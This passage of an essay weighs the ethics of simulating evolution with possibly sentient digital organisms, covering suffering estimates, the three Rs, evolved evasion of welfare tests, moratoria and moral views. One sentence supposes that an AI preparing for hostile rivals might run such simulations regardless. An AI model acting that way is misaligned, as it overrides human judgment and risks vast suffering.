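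The formula gives the right answer only if b is averaged over seconds rather than over lives. Suppose 998 young frogs live for one day each, with a badness of 0.5, and two adults live for 1,000 days each, with a badness of −0.1 because they are mildly happy. The young contribute 499 units of suffering and the adults 200 units of happiness, for a net total of 299 units of suffering. Averaging badness over the 1,000 frogs gives almost 0.5, since nearly all of them died young. Multiplying this by their total of 2,998 days of life gives about 1,500 units, five times the correct total. Species that differ in their chance of being sentient also need separate calculations.

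Changing one quantity can change another. Letting every organism reproduce a little, as in the earlier example, would require about four times as many lives for the same amount of evolution. If nothing else changed, total suffering would fall only if this made the average second of life less than about a quarter as bad.

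## How could a simulation of evolution be designed to contain less suffering?

A designer could replace the simulated animals with something that can't feel, create fewer of them, or make their lives less bad. Biologists group protections for laboratory animals in the same way, under the three Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. Replacement means finding methods that don't use animals, reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals, and refinement means causing the remaining animals less pain and distress. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) suggested that something like the three Rs should guide research on some digital creatures, but said that the practical details still needed work.

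Each measure lowers at least one of the five quantities that make up the expected suffering: the number of runs (R), the lives in each run (N), the length of a life (D), the probability of sentience (p) and the badness of an average second (b). Each also loses information, and for some research questions the loss is fatal:

| Measure | What it cuts | Research it would ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Population equations | N | How new behaviour or new kinds of mind evolve |
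| Learned predictors of fitness | N | What evolves that nobody has seen before |
| Brains too simple to feel | p | How learning, feeling or moral belief evolved |
| Fewer runs | R | How often rare events happen |
| Small broods | N | How the young evolved to survive |
| Early stopping | N | Slow developments and complete histories |
| Evolved ancestors | N, though p may rise | How often intelligence arises from simple beginnings |
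| Scoring by tests | b | How hunting and hunger shape evolution |
| Painless removal | D and b | Healing, and how animals survive starvation |
| Limits on bad states | b | What intense or lasting pain is for |

Researchers already use most of these measures, but to save computing time or make evolution work better. There seems to be no published simulation whose designers adopted one for the organisms' sake. Limits on bad feelings are only a proposal, since nobody knows which states inside a program, if any, are feelings.

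### Replacement

UKRI's *Replacement, refinement and reduction* describes two kinds of replacement of animals in research that Britain's Medical Research Council recognises. An absolute replacement involves no animals at any point. A relative replacement uses organisms that the law on animal experiments doesn't protect, which in Britain means anything other than vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. The council counts computer modelling as an absolute replacement, but that holds only if nothing in the model can feel.

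Equations are the safest replacement because they contain no individual animals, and they can describe both evolution and ecology. Breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation by multiplying the parents' difference from the average by the share of that difference their young inherit. If the hares that escape foxes run 4 kilometres an hour faster than average, and their young inherit half of the difference, the next generation will run 2 kilometres an hour faster. But the calculation works only for a limited number of generations and only for a trait that already exists, so it can't predict that hares will start digging burrows.

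A simulation could create fewer animals by training a model to predict the fitness of most genomes instead of simulating their lives. The program might simulate 50 genomes out of every 1,000 from birth to death, train a network on the results to predict the number of young from the genome, and use its predictions for the other 950. It would then create a twentieth as many animals. Engineers do something similar when each full test of a design is expensive.

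Choosing the genomes with the highest predictions favors those that the predictor overestimates. Suppose that all 1,000 genomes would really leave 10 young, and that the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of its predictions are within 2 of the truth. The highest prediction will be about 16.5, and the program will breed from a genome that is no better than the rest. The program can catch such errors by simulating the genomes with the highest predictions, but this creates more animals. The predictor is also least reliable for genomes unlike any it was trained on, which are the ones that matter in a study of how new abilities arise.

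Giving simulated animals simple brains is a form of relative replacement. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) argues that if scientists could identify a condition necessary for consciousness, developers could build useful systems that don't meet it. The paper also recommends adding only the capabilities a system needs for its purpose. A biologist simulating the evolution of camouflage could follow this advice today, because the simulated prey need only a few rules.

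However, a designer can't easily be sure that a brain is simple enough. Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, points out that most prominent theories of consciousness, on some obvious readings, imply that networks of fewer than ten units are conscious. Dung finds this implausible and concludes that the theories are too vague to settle which machines are conscious. A designer can therefore lower p by simplifying a brain but can't show that p has reached zero.

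A designer could sometimes replace one ability with another that does the same job. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 post about ways to avoid creating digital minds, treats learning throughout life as one sign that a system might matter morally. It suggests that an added memory store could provide some of the same benefits. A simulated bird, for example, could look up the location of food in a table instead of remembering it. This would have little effect on a study of how flocks spread out, but it would make the simulation unsuitable for studying memory.

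### Reduction

The easiest way to reduce suffering is to run fewer simulations. Drescher notes that the statistical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If intelligence arises in one run in ten, a researcher who makes 100 runs will typically measure this rate to within 3 percentage points. With 10,000 runs the error is 0.3 points, and with a million it is 0.03. Stopping at 10,000 would prevent 99 percent of the suffering in the million runs, and it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on the extra precision. More runs would be needed if the rate were one in a million, because intelligence would probably not arise in any of the 10,000.

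Smaller broods weaken selection, but they can still greatly reduce the number of births needed for a given amount of evolution. Suppose that each mother has 1,000 young and that the best 0.2 percent of all the young survive. On a trait that follows a bell curve, the survivors average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If each mother has four young and the best half survive, they average 0.8. Evolution then needs about four times as many generations, but each has 1/250 as many births, so the total number of births falls by a factor of about 63. If many of the early deaths are due to bad luck, smaller broods weaken selection even less.

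This saving disappears when a population is waiting for a rare mutation, because a mutation that occurs once in a billion births takes about a billion births to appear, regardless of how many young each mother has. A designer who needs large broods for this reason could give the young working brains only after the age by which most of them have died. That would lower p for the animals with the worst lives, but it would only work if the survival of the young depended on luck or body shape rather than behavior.

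Early stopping saves the most simulated time when a researcher can tell which runs have become uninformative. Suppose she plans 1,000 runs of 500 million years each. After 100 million years, 100 of them contain promising animals. She continues those, along with a random tenth of the other 900, and stops the rest. The total falls from 500 billion simulated years to 176 billion. If intelligence evolves in one of the 90 unpromising runs she kept, she counts it as ten cases so her estimate isn't biased against runs that develop slowly. The estimate is less precise because a few runs count for so much. But if she had stopped all 900, she would have learned nothing about intelligence that develops late from an unpromising start.

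Starting from evolved ancestors can prevent even more suffering. A researcher interested in tool use could begin with something like an early crow and simulate 5 million years instead of 500 million, which is 1 percent of the time. Tierra already saves genomes, and Ray could restart a run from them. But a crow is more likely to be sentient than the average animal in the longer history. If it were ten times as likely, the expected suffering would fall to a tenth, not a hundredth. The crow's traits would also reflect its ancestors' history on Earth, so these runs could not show whether anything like a crow would evolve elsewhere.

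### Refinement

Selecting creatures by their test scores removes the need for hunger and predators, but the population evolves to pass the test, which may not produce the behavior the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects researchers' stories of this problem. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over a ten-second life. He hoped they would walk, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. Sims solved this by letting each body settle before scoring began.

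An engineer can keep correcting tests in this way because she knows what she wants, but a biologist who asks what would evolve without a chosen goal can't use tests.

Painless removal means deleting an animal once it has no chance of surviving. As Price's equation implies, this usually doesn't affect which genes spread. The program might have to leave a mindless body for predators and scavengers to eat, and it should not remove animals that are still helping their relatives. With those adjustments, painless removal seems to offer the best tradeoff between reducing suffering and preserving information, at least when most of the suffering comes in the last hours of life.

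Removing starving organisms early works only if their death is already certain. Suppose a designer changes Polyworld so that organisms die when their energy falls to 20 instead of 0. Selection would then favour organisms that search desperately for food at 30 or 40, and if hunger feels bad, it would come to feel worst at those levels. The designer would also remove some organisms that could have recovered, and would lose any chance of studying how animals survive starvation.

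Limiting how long pain lasts could prevent a great deal of suffering. Suppose the pain of an injury lasts 24 hours at full strength. If it halved every ten minutes instead, the total would equal about 14 minutes at full strength, or 1 percent of the original. The animal would still learn to avoid whatever hurt it, but it might run on a broken leg, so the designer would have to make injured animals rest in some other way. Limiting the intensity of pain would also reduce suffering, provided that the animal could still rank its needs.

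Making an animal feel better about its situation is not always an improvement. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) object to building AI systems that deserve as much consideration as people but cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. They want such systems to have self-respect and the freedom to explore other values. A simulated person who felt content while starving would suffer less than one who didn't, but on this view her designer would still have wronged her. The objection is weaker for a simulated frog, which has no values to explore.

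### Combining three measures

Savings multiply when measures act on different quantities. In the earlier example, the expected suffering in a million reruns equalled 10^40 seconds of severe pain. Suppose that a researcher studying tool use makes three changes:

| Change | Quantity | Suffering divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Equations stand in for all but one animal in 1,000 | N | 1,000 |
| 10,000 runs replace the million | R | 100 |
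| Pain fades quickly, which makes the average second a quarter as bad | b | 4 |

Together these changes divide the suffering by 400,000, which reduces it from a possible s-risk to a possible disaster on the scale of Earth's history. The remaining 2.5 × 10^34 seconds of severe pain is still two and a half times the expected suffering in a single faithful rerun.

The real reduction in suffering would probably be smaller, because the animals she still simulates are the cleverest ones. If their chance of sentience is 10 percent instead of the 1 percent assumed in that example, the suffering falls by a factor of only 40,000.

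Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when two measures prevent the same suffering. Suppose that early deaths cause 90 percent of the suffering in a run. Small broods that prevented 95 percent of these deaths would leave 14.5 percent of the suffering, and so would painless removal that made each early death 95 percent less bad. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.1 percent. But neither measure helps the animals that grow up, which account for 10 percent of the suffering, so about 10.2 percent would remain.

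### How evolution can undo a measure

A simulated population keeps changing after the designer has finished. This caused problems for Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, in a case that Lehman and colleagues describe. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that perform logic tasks run faster and so copy themselves sooner, which made it hard to isolate the benefit of withstanding mutations. He therefore tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Each time a mutation occurred, the program paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

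Copying rates stayed level at first, then unexpectedly began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, in effect "playing dead", and to copy themselves quickly everywhere else. The program had deleted the fast mutants that lacked this response and left the ones that had it, so the organisms didn't need to understand the test.

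Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the main environment. Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test and having the program track copying rates along each line of descent. During an organism's ordinary life, the program deleted it if it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

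A welfare test could fail in the same way. Suppose a program gives each newborn animal a brief shock and deletes those that react as if in agony. Selection will favour animals that keep still during the test, even if they feel as much pain as before.

Ofria's solution would be hard to apply to pain, because a program can measure copying rates directly but can only look for signs of pain. Selection could remove those signs from a population under test without removing the pain. This is the reverse of a problem Dung warns about, which is that engineers can usually build a system that shows a proposed sign of consciousness without the deeper organisation the sign is supposed to reveal.

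Evolving programs can also get around limits. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. When researchers limited the programs' processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and repaired nothing. A cap on pain could fail in a way that is harder to notice. If a pain signal can't go above 10, a mutation that makes the rest of the brain respond twice as strongly has the same effect as a signal of 20, and it will spread if stronger reactions save lives. A forum comment titled *Why Darwinian evolution?* predicts that evolution will generally give complex, mobile creatures with senses something that acts like pain. This is only an opinion, but a designer would be unwise to assume it is wrong.

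A designer could make intense states use up resources, as the "Sentience Bargain" of Alonso and Schuck-Paim describes in real animals. If stronger pain saved 2 young in every 100 but used energy that would have fed 3, selection would work against it. Alternatively, the designer could prevent mutations from changing certain parts of the brain. Either way, the simulation would no longer show how pain evolves when nobody interferes.

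### Avoiding doubtful minds

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose a stricter rule, the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. It advises against creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as a human being, because any way of treating it could be a terrible mistake. For example, rescuers at a fire might have to choose between saving six such robots and five humans. If they save the robots, they may let five people die for machines that feel nothing, but if they save the humans, they may abandon six beings who matter as much as anyone.

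Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend that artificial life researchers consider the policy. It suits systems such as Tierra, which stay well below the doubtful range, but it is very hard to combine with recapitulation. A population that begins as mindless programs and ends as something like people must pass through a stage at which its status is unclear. A researcher following the policy would have to stop before that stage, and so would never reach the event that many of these projects are meant to study.

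The policy also doesn't cover most of the animals in a rerun, because it concerns beings that might have human status. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether a similar rule should apply to AI that resembles other vertebrates, since people already disagree so much about what they owe to real ones. A version that covered frogs and flies would rule out nearly every detailed simulation of animal life. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that even their own version might be "quite restrictive", though it would become less so as scientists learned more about consciousness. One of their reasons for caution is that creating such AI is likely to be optional. A biologist's simulations are optional, but an AI preparing to meet hostile rivals might think it has to run them.

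### Watching for signs of suffering

Butlin and Lappas prefer supervised research on artificial consciousness to a moratorium. They want organisations to commit publicly and voluntarily to assessing their systems for consciousness at several stages of development, with independent experts auditing the process. Organisations would run fewer copies for less time, and would understand each system before building one with richer abilities. If they came to believe they had accidentally created a conscious system, they would generally pause the work. Butlin and Lappas think such accidents are possible. Perceiver, an AI design from 2021, contained some elements of a global workspace, although its developers hadn't intended this.

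*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* considers what governments could require. An AI system that showed many signs of moral status would have to undergo further tests, and its developer might need a licence and have to report on how it was treating the system. Developers could also look inside a system during training for structures associated with consciousness and adjust the training to prevent them from forming. As far as the post's author knows, nobody is investing in this idea.

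Animal research shows that licensing can work in practice. Bostrom describes the British system, in which an experiment on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs separate licences for the project, each researcher and the establishment, and each project must pass an assessment of its harms and benefits. Suffering would be harder to recognise in a simulation than in a laboratory, where inspectors know roughly what a distressed mouse looks like. According to Dung, inferences from animal behaviour are reasonable partly because animals share ancestry and biology with us, and machines don't. A simulation that begins with a close copy of a real animal would therefore be easier for inspectors to judge than one that begins with random networks.

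The signs also fit simulated evolution badly. The 2026 post lists having a body and learning continually among the features that could count towards moral status. Developers of office software can avoid both, but biologists who simulate animal evolution usually want them. Their simulations would trigger the extra tests almost from the start, so the tests would have to distinguish a worm from a crow to be useful.

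Monitoring would also have to be automatic, because a simulation could run too fast for people to inspect. If a run covered 500 million years in three weeks, as in Drescher's estimate, someone who checked it once a day would miss about 24 million years between visits. A monitor that deleted individual animals would create the same selection pressure as Ofria's test, whereas one that paused the whole run would not favour any animal over its neighbours. With many runs, though, the ones that continued would be those whose animals showed the fewest signs of suffering, whether or not they suffered least.

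## Could it be right to run a simulation of evolution whose organisms suffer?

On most moral views, it would be wrong to run a faithful copy of Earth's evolution if its animals could feel and most of them had short, miserable lives. A smaller simulation is easier to defend, especially if every animal that suffers also has a life that is good for it. Moral views disagree most about whether benefits to others can justify the suffering, and about what people owe the animals they create.

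### Could the benefits outweigh the suffering?

Utilitarians can defend running a simulation whose organisms suffer by comparing it to having a child. Parents know that any child will sometimes be ill, frightened and bereaved, yet few people think it wrong to have a child who will probably enjoy life. On this view, if a simulated ecosystem contained more happiness than suffering, creating it would make the world better, and what the researchers learned would be a further benefit.

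If the animals' lives were bad on balance, the knowledge gained would have to do enough good to outweigh the harm. With the illustrative figures used earlier for severity, one faithful rerun would contain a net 10^36 seconds of severe pain if its animals were sentient. Suppose the discoveries lifted ten billion people from indifference to bliss as intense as that pain, for a billion years each. That would be about 3 × 10^26 seconds of bliss, or roughly one three-billionth of the amount needed.

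Only a civilization spread across many stars could learn enough of value to justify the suffering. If its future held 10^35 blissful beings who each lived for a century, the discoveries would have to improve their lives by only about one part in 300 million. The argument from knowledge is therefore strongest for an operator who expects an enormous future. But such an operator could justify almost any experiment in the same way, which is a reason to distrust the argument.

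Many people deny that pleasure can outweigh suffering when the suffering is severe and someone else gets the pleasure. In a story by Ursula Le Guin, the happiness of a city called Omelas depends on the misery of one child locked in a basement. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* uses the story to question whether an expected surplus of pleasure justifies creating a world. Some experiences, such as burning alive in a wildfire, may be so bad that no amount of pleasure makes up for them. In a simulated forest, a fawn that burns to death also gets nothing from the new grass that other deer enjoy afterwards.

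Taken strictly, this view seems to forbid having children, since a few of the millions born each year will suffer terribly. Its defenders can reply that most children benefit from being born, and that parents usually take the risk partly for the children's sake. That reply seems reasonable for the ordinary risks of parenthood, but it doesn't justify creating a species like the frogs in the example, because the operator knows before she starts that 998 of every 1,000 young will die early.

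### Does a creature owe its creator anything?

A defender of the simulation can also argue that it wrongs nobody, provided that every life in it is worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the difficulty behind this argument the non-identity problem. Suppose the operator could have given the simulated planet milder winters. Different hares would have met and mated, so after a few generations all the hares would have been different individuals. A hare born after that point in the harsh world would never have existed in the mild one, so the mild world would not have been better for it. If wronging someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the operator has not wronged that hare.

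The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges this defence with an example. A creator builds a Heaven, where artificial beings blissfully play harps, and a Hell, where he tortures them. One of them, Job, protests as he is moved from Heaven to Hell. The creator answers that Job's time in Heaven makes his life as a whole worth living, and that Job owes him every moment of it. The creator might never have made Job without the chance to torture him.

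The creator's answer might work if his only choice had been whether to make Job with this exact future or not at all. But Job already exists when the creator decides to move him, and he would be better off staying in Heaven. The operator of a simulation is in the same position whenever she lets a living hare starve. The non-identity problem may excuse her choice of climate, but not her failure to help the hare. Locking the program in advance so that she can't intervene wouldn't excuse her either, just as nobody would excuse parents who arranged to be unable to feed their child.

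In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) describe a couple who have a child, raise him happily for eight years and then kill him painlessly because they would rather buy a boat. They would never have had him if they had been obliged to support him until he was eighteen. This plainly doesn't excuse the killing, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think it wouldn't excuse destroying an AI with a human-like mind either. They are less sure about killing a steer that lives happily on a ranch and would not have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to slaughter it.

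Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creators owe more to such an AI than to a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and its nature. Someone who runs a simulated world can cause disasters, raise the dead and return to a saved point in history. They think she probably also has a god's obligation to make sure the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly.

A researcher might say that the suffering in her simulation isn't needless, because the experiment depends on it. Parents couldn't use that defense for hurting a child. It is less clear whether the defense fails for frogs, since many people accept some harm to animals for human purposes. If the duty to avoid causing suffering grows with the complexity of the mind, a researcher's obligations would grow as her organisms evolved more complex minds.

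### Seeding other planets

Philosophers have debated a real-world version of this choice. Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of lifeless planets with microbes, which might eventually evolve into animals. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) sets out the case in favour. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. Life may be rare in the galaxy, and humanity may destroy itself before sending any elsewhere. If life is valuable in itself, a few probes could do immense good.

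Seeding other planets with microbes could do immense harm if the microbes' descendants suffered as wild animals do. Sivula concludes that humanity should wait until research shows whether suffering would predominate and whether the seeders could reduce it. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, also recommend a temporary moratorium.

The argument for preserving life gives little support to simulations. A simulated biosphere lasts only while somebody powers the computer, and people who value life in itself may not count programs as alive. One advantage of simulations is that somebody learns from them, whereas people who seeded a planet with life would almost certainly never see the result.

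In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, Gary O'Brien (2021) argues that creators have duties to their sentient creations, and that people who seed other planets with life can't meet those duties. Someone running a simulation can watch the organisms, help them and stop the run. A simulation is therefore easier to justify than panspermia if the operator uses these powers, but harder to excuse if she doesn't.

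Seeding a planet is also very hard to undo, which *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* counts as a reason to wait. An operator can end a simulation at any time, though that doesn't help the animals that have already suffered. If she decided that she should never have started it, she wouldn't have to delete the living animals. The paper answers a similar challenge about wildlife on Earth by noting that people can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. The operator could prevent new births and look after the remaining animals.

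### The problem of evil

Tomasik compares the creators of new ecosystems, including virtual ones, with a God who made a cruel natural world. Theologians have long tried to explain why a good and all-powerful God would make such a world. In a well-known 1979 example, the philosopher William Rowe imagines a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and dies after several days of agony that nobody sees and that seems to lead to no good.

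John Hick argued that hardship lets people develop virtues such as courage and compassion. This does little to justify the fawn's suffering, and in a rerun of evolution, animals would suffer for hundreds of millions of years before any creature could develop such virtues. The theologian Christopher Southgate suggests instead that natural selection may have been the only way to create such a variety of creatures. Critics reply that an all-powerful God should have had other ways. A biologist has a better excuse than God would, because she can't study what natural selection does without natural selection, but she could choose to leave her question unanswered.

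Southgate also hopes for an afterlife for animals that never had a chance to flourish. The operator of a simulation could provide one. In the earlier frog example, each of the 998 young suffered 0.5 units during its single day of life, while the adults gained 0.1 units of happiness a day. Suppose the program moved each dying young frog to a safe pond, where it recovered and was as happy as the adults for ten more days. It would gain 1 unit of happiness, twice what it had suffered. The frogs in the pond would leave no offspring, so selection would go on as before. The simulation would need about 4.3 times as much computing power.

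Every frog would then have a life worth living, and each would be compensated for its own suffering, which would answer the objection about benefits to others. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks that no later pleasure can make up for agony, and Job could still point out that his time in Heaven did not justify sending him to Hell.

### What do the rules for animal research allow?

Regulators already weigh knowledge against animal suffering. In 1986, the biologist Patrick Bateson proposed judging experiments by the quality of the research, the likelihood of benefit and the amount of suffering. Under his scheme, severe suffering is acceptable only when the research is very good and very likely to help. European Union law normally forbids experiments that cause severe pain if the pain is likely to last and nobody can relieve it, even if the research would be beneficial, though governments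 can make exceptions.

These rules don't support the idea that creatures owe a debt to their creators. Breeders produce most laboratory mice for research, but regulators don't treat this as permission to hurt them. The limit on severe pain would also count against any simulation in which sentient animals routinely starved over several days.

The comparison with animal research fails because the scales are so different. British laboratories carried out about 2.7 million procedures on living animals in 2023. At that rate, they would need about 4 × 10^25 years to reach the 10^32 lives in a low estimate for one rerun of evolution. Laboratory staff can also relieve an animal's pain or kill it humanely when it suffers too much, whereas animals in a faithful simulation of nature would die as wild ones do. Suffering is also harder to recognise in a program than in a mouse.

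The rules for animals would also no longer be appropriate if the simulation produced people. The Declaration of Helsinki, which guides medical research on humans, puts the rights and interests of each participant above the search for knowledge. It also requires consent from participants who can give it, and nobody can consent to being born into an experiment.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that nobody can calculate this risk without better theories of consciousness and suffering. Governments could lift the ban early or extend it as those theories improved.

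Metzinger thinks biological evolution caused a first "explosion" of suffering on Earth, and he wants to prevent a second one in machines. A simulation that repeated evolution with sentient animals would be an almost literal case of what he wants to prevent.

Metzinger proposes that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that it wants to end, and experiences those states as simply real instead of as representations in its own mind. Engineers might be able to build a conscious machine that fails one of these four conditions, but simulated evolution may be less likely to produce one. Metzinger thinks biological evolution rarely produced minds that recognise their experiences as representations because this recognition takes extra processing, and selection on a computer could favour minds that lack it for the same reason.

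*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (Krzanowski, 2024) objects that Metzinger makes a category error by assuming that imaginary machines would suffer as real animals do. This misses the main point, because a precautionary ban requires only a serious possibility of suffering, and Metzinger accepts that a self-conscious being might not suffer at all. Krzanowski has a stronger point in asking for more than speculation before anyone bans research. In his proposal, Metzinger doesn't specify how likely consciousness has to be before a project "knowingly risks" it.

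A ban would also have drawbacks. It could block useful technology, and a classical utilitarian would also count the loss of happy artificial lives. Metzinger gives that loss less weight because he thinks preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. He recognises a more awkward problem, that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

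A ban would be difficult to enforce. Metzinger expects companies to find artificial suffering commercially attractive if it makes machines learn faster. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and reports that the group cut this risk from its final documents, mainly because of industry lobbyists. Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a distant computer was simulating. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* proposes that if governments can't prevent artificial sentience, they should at least ban artificial suffering. But that narrower ban could be even harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to work out how a program felt as well as whether it felt anything.

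A ban until 2050 would make little difference to faithful reruns of evolution, which need far more energy than anyone is likely to have by then. It would mainly affect smaller simulations, and it might set a precedent for later ones.

### What if the organisms might not be sentient?

Suppose a small simulation would produce knowledge worth 50 units, and its animals would suffer a net 1,000 units if they were sentient. Someone who maximizes expected value would run it if the chance of sentience were 1 percent, because the expected suffering would be 10 units. She would cancel it if the chance were above 5 percent, where the expected suffering exceeds the value of the knowledge. At 50 percent, for example, the expected suffering would be 500 units.

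For a faithful rerun of evolution, the expected suffering is 10^34 seconds of severe pain if the probability of sentience is 1 percent, and 5 × 10^35 seconds if it is 50 percent. Benefits confined to Earth would be far too small to outweigh either amount. The probability of sentience can therefore decide whether a small project is acceptable, but it makes little difference to a very large one unless that probability is extremely low.

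The other moral views respond to the probability differently:

| View | At 1 percent | At 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and knowledge can outweigh suffering | Run it if the benefits exceed a hundredth of the possible net suffering | Run it only if they exceed half |
| Benefits to others can't outweigh severe suffering | Depends on how much risk is tolerable | Don't run it |
| Creators have special duties | Take precautions, and don't run it if the possible harm is grave | Treat the animals as sentient |
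| A life worth living wrongs nobody | Run it if the lives would be worth living | The same |

The view that severe suffering can't be outweighed has to allow risks below some threshold, because even driving to work carries a tiny chance of causing somebody agony. A 1 percent risk would probably be too high for a large simulation. A demolition crew that thought there was a 1 percent chance of a child in the building would have to search it first, but the operator of a simulation has no reliable way to check whether its organisms can feel. On the last view, the answer depends only on what the organisms' lives would be like if they could feel, whatever the chance that they can.

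Nobody knows how to calculate these probabilities, though. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* argues that we can't rely on scientific progress alone to settle what we should do, and favours combining expected value with deliberation. For a simulation, that could mean requiring its operator to defend the project to people with different theories of consciousness and moral views.

Waiting for better evidence can be very valuable when the animals are unlikely to be sentient but would suffer greatly if they were. Suppose the knowledge is worth 50 units, the animals would suffer 5,000 units if sentient, and the chance of sentience is 1 percent. Running the simulation now has an expected value of zero, the same as cancelling it. If later research could show whether the animals would feel anything, the operator could wait and run the simulation only if they wouldn't. There is a 99 percent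 chance of that result, so waiting has an expected value of 49.5 units, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

Research may never settle the question, and some decisions can't wait indefinitely. Sandberg warns in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that people who might seed other planets are under "cosmic time pressure". A biologist who wants to know how often intelligence evolves has no such deadline, because the answer will be the same in a century.
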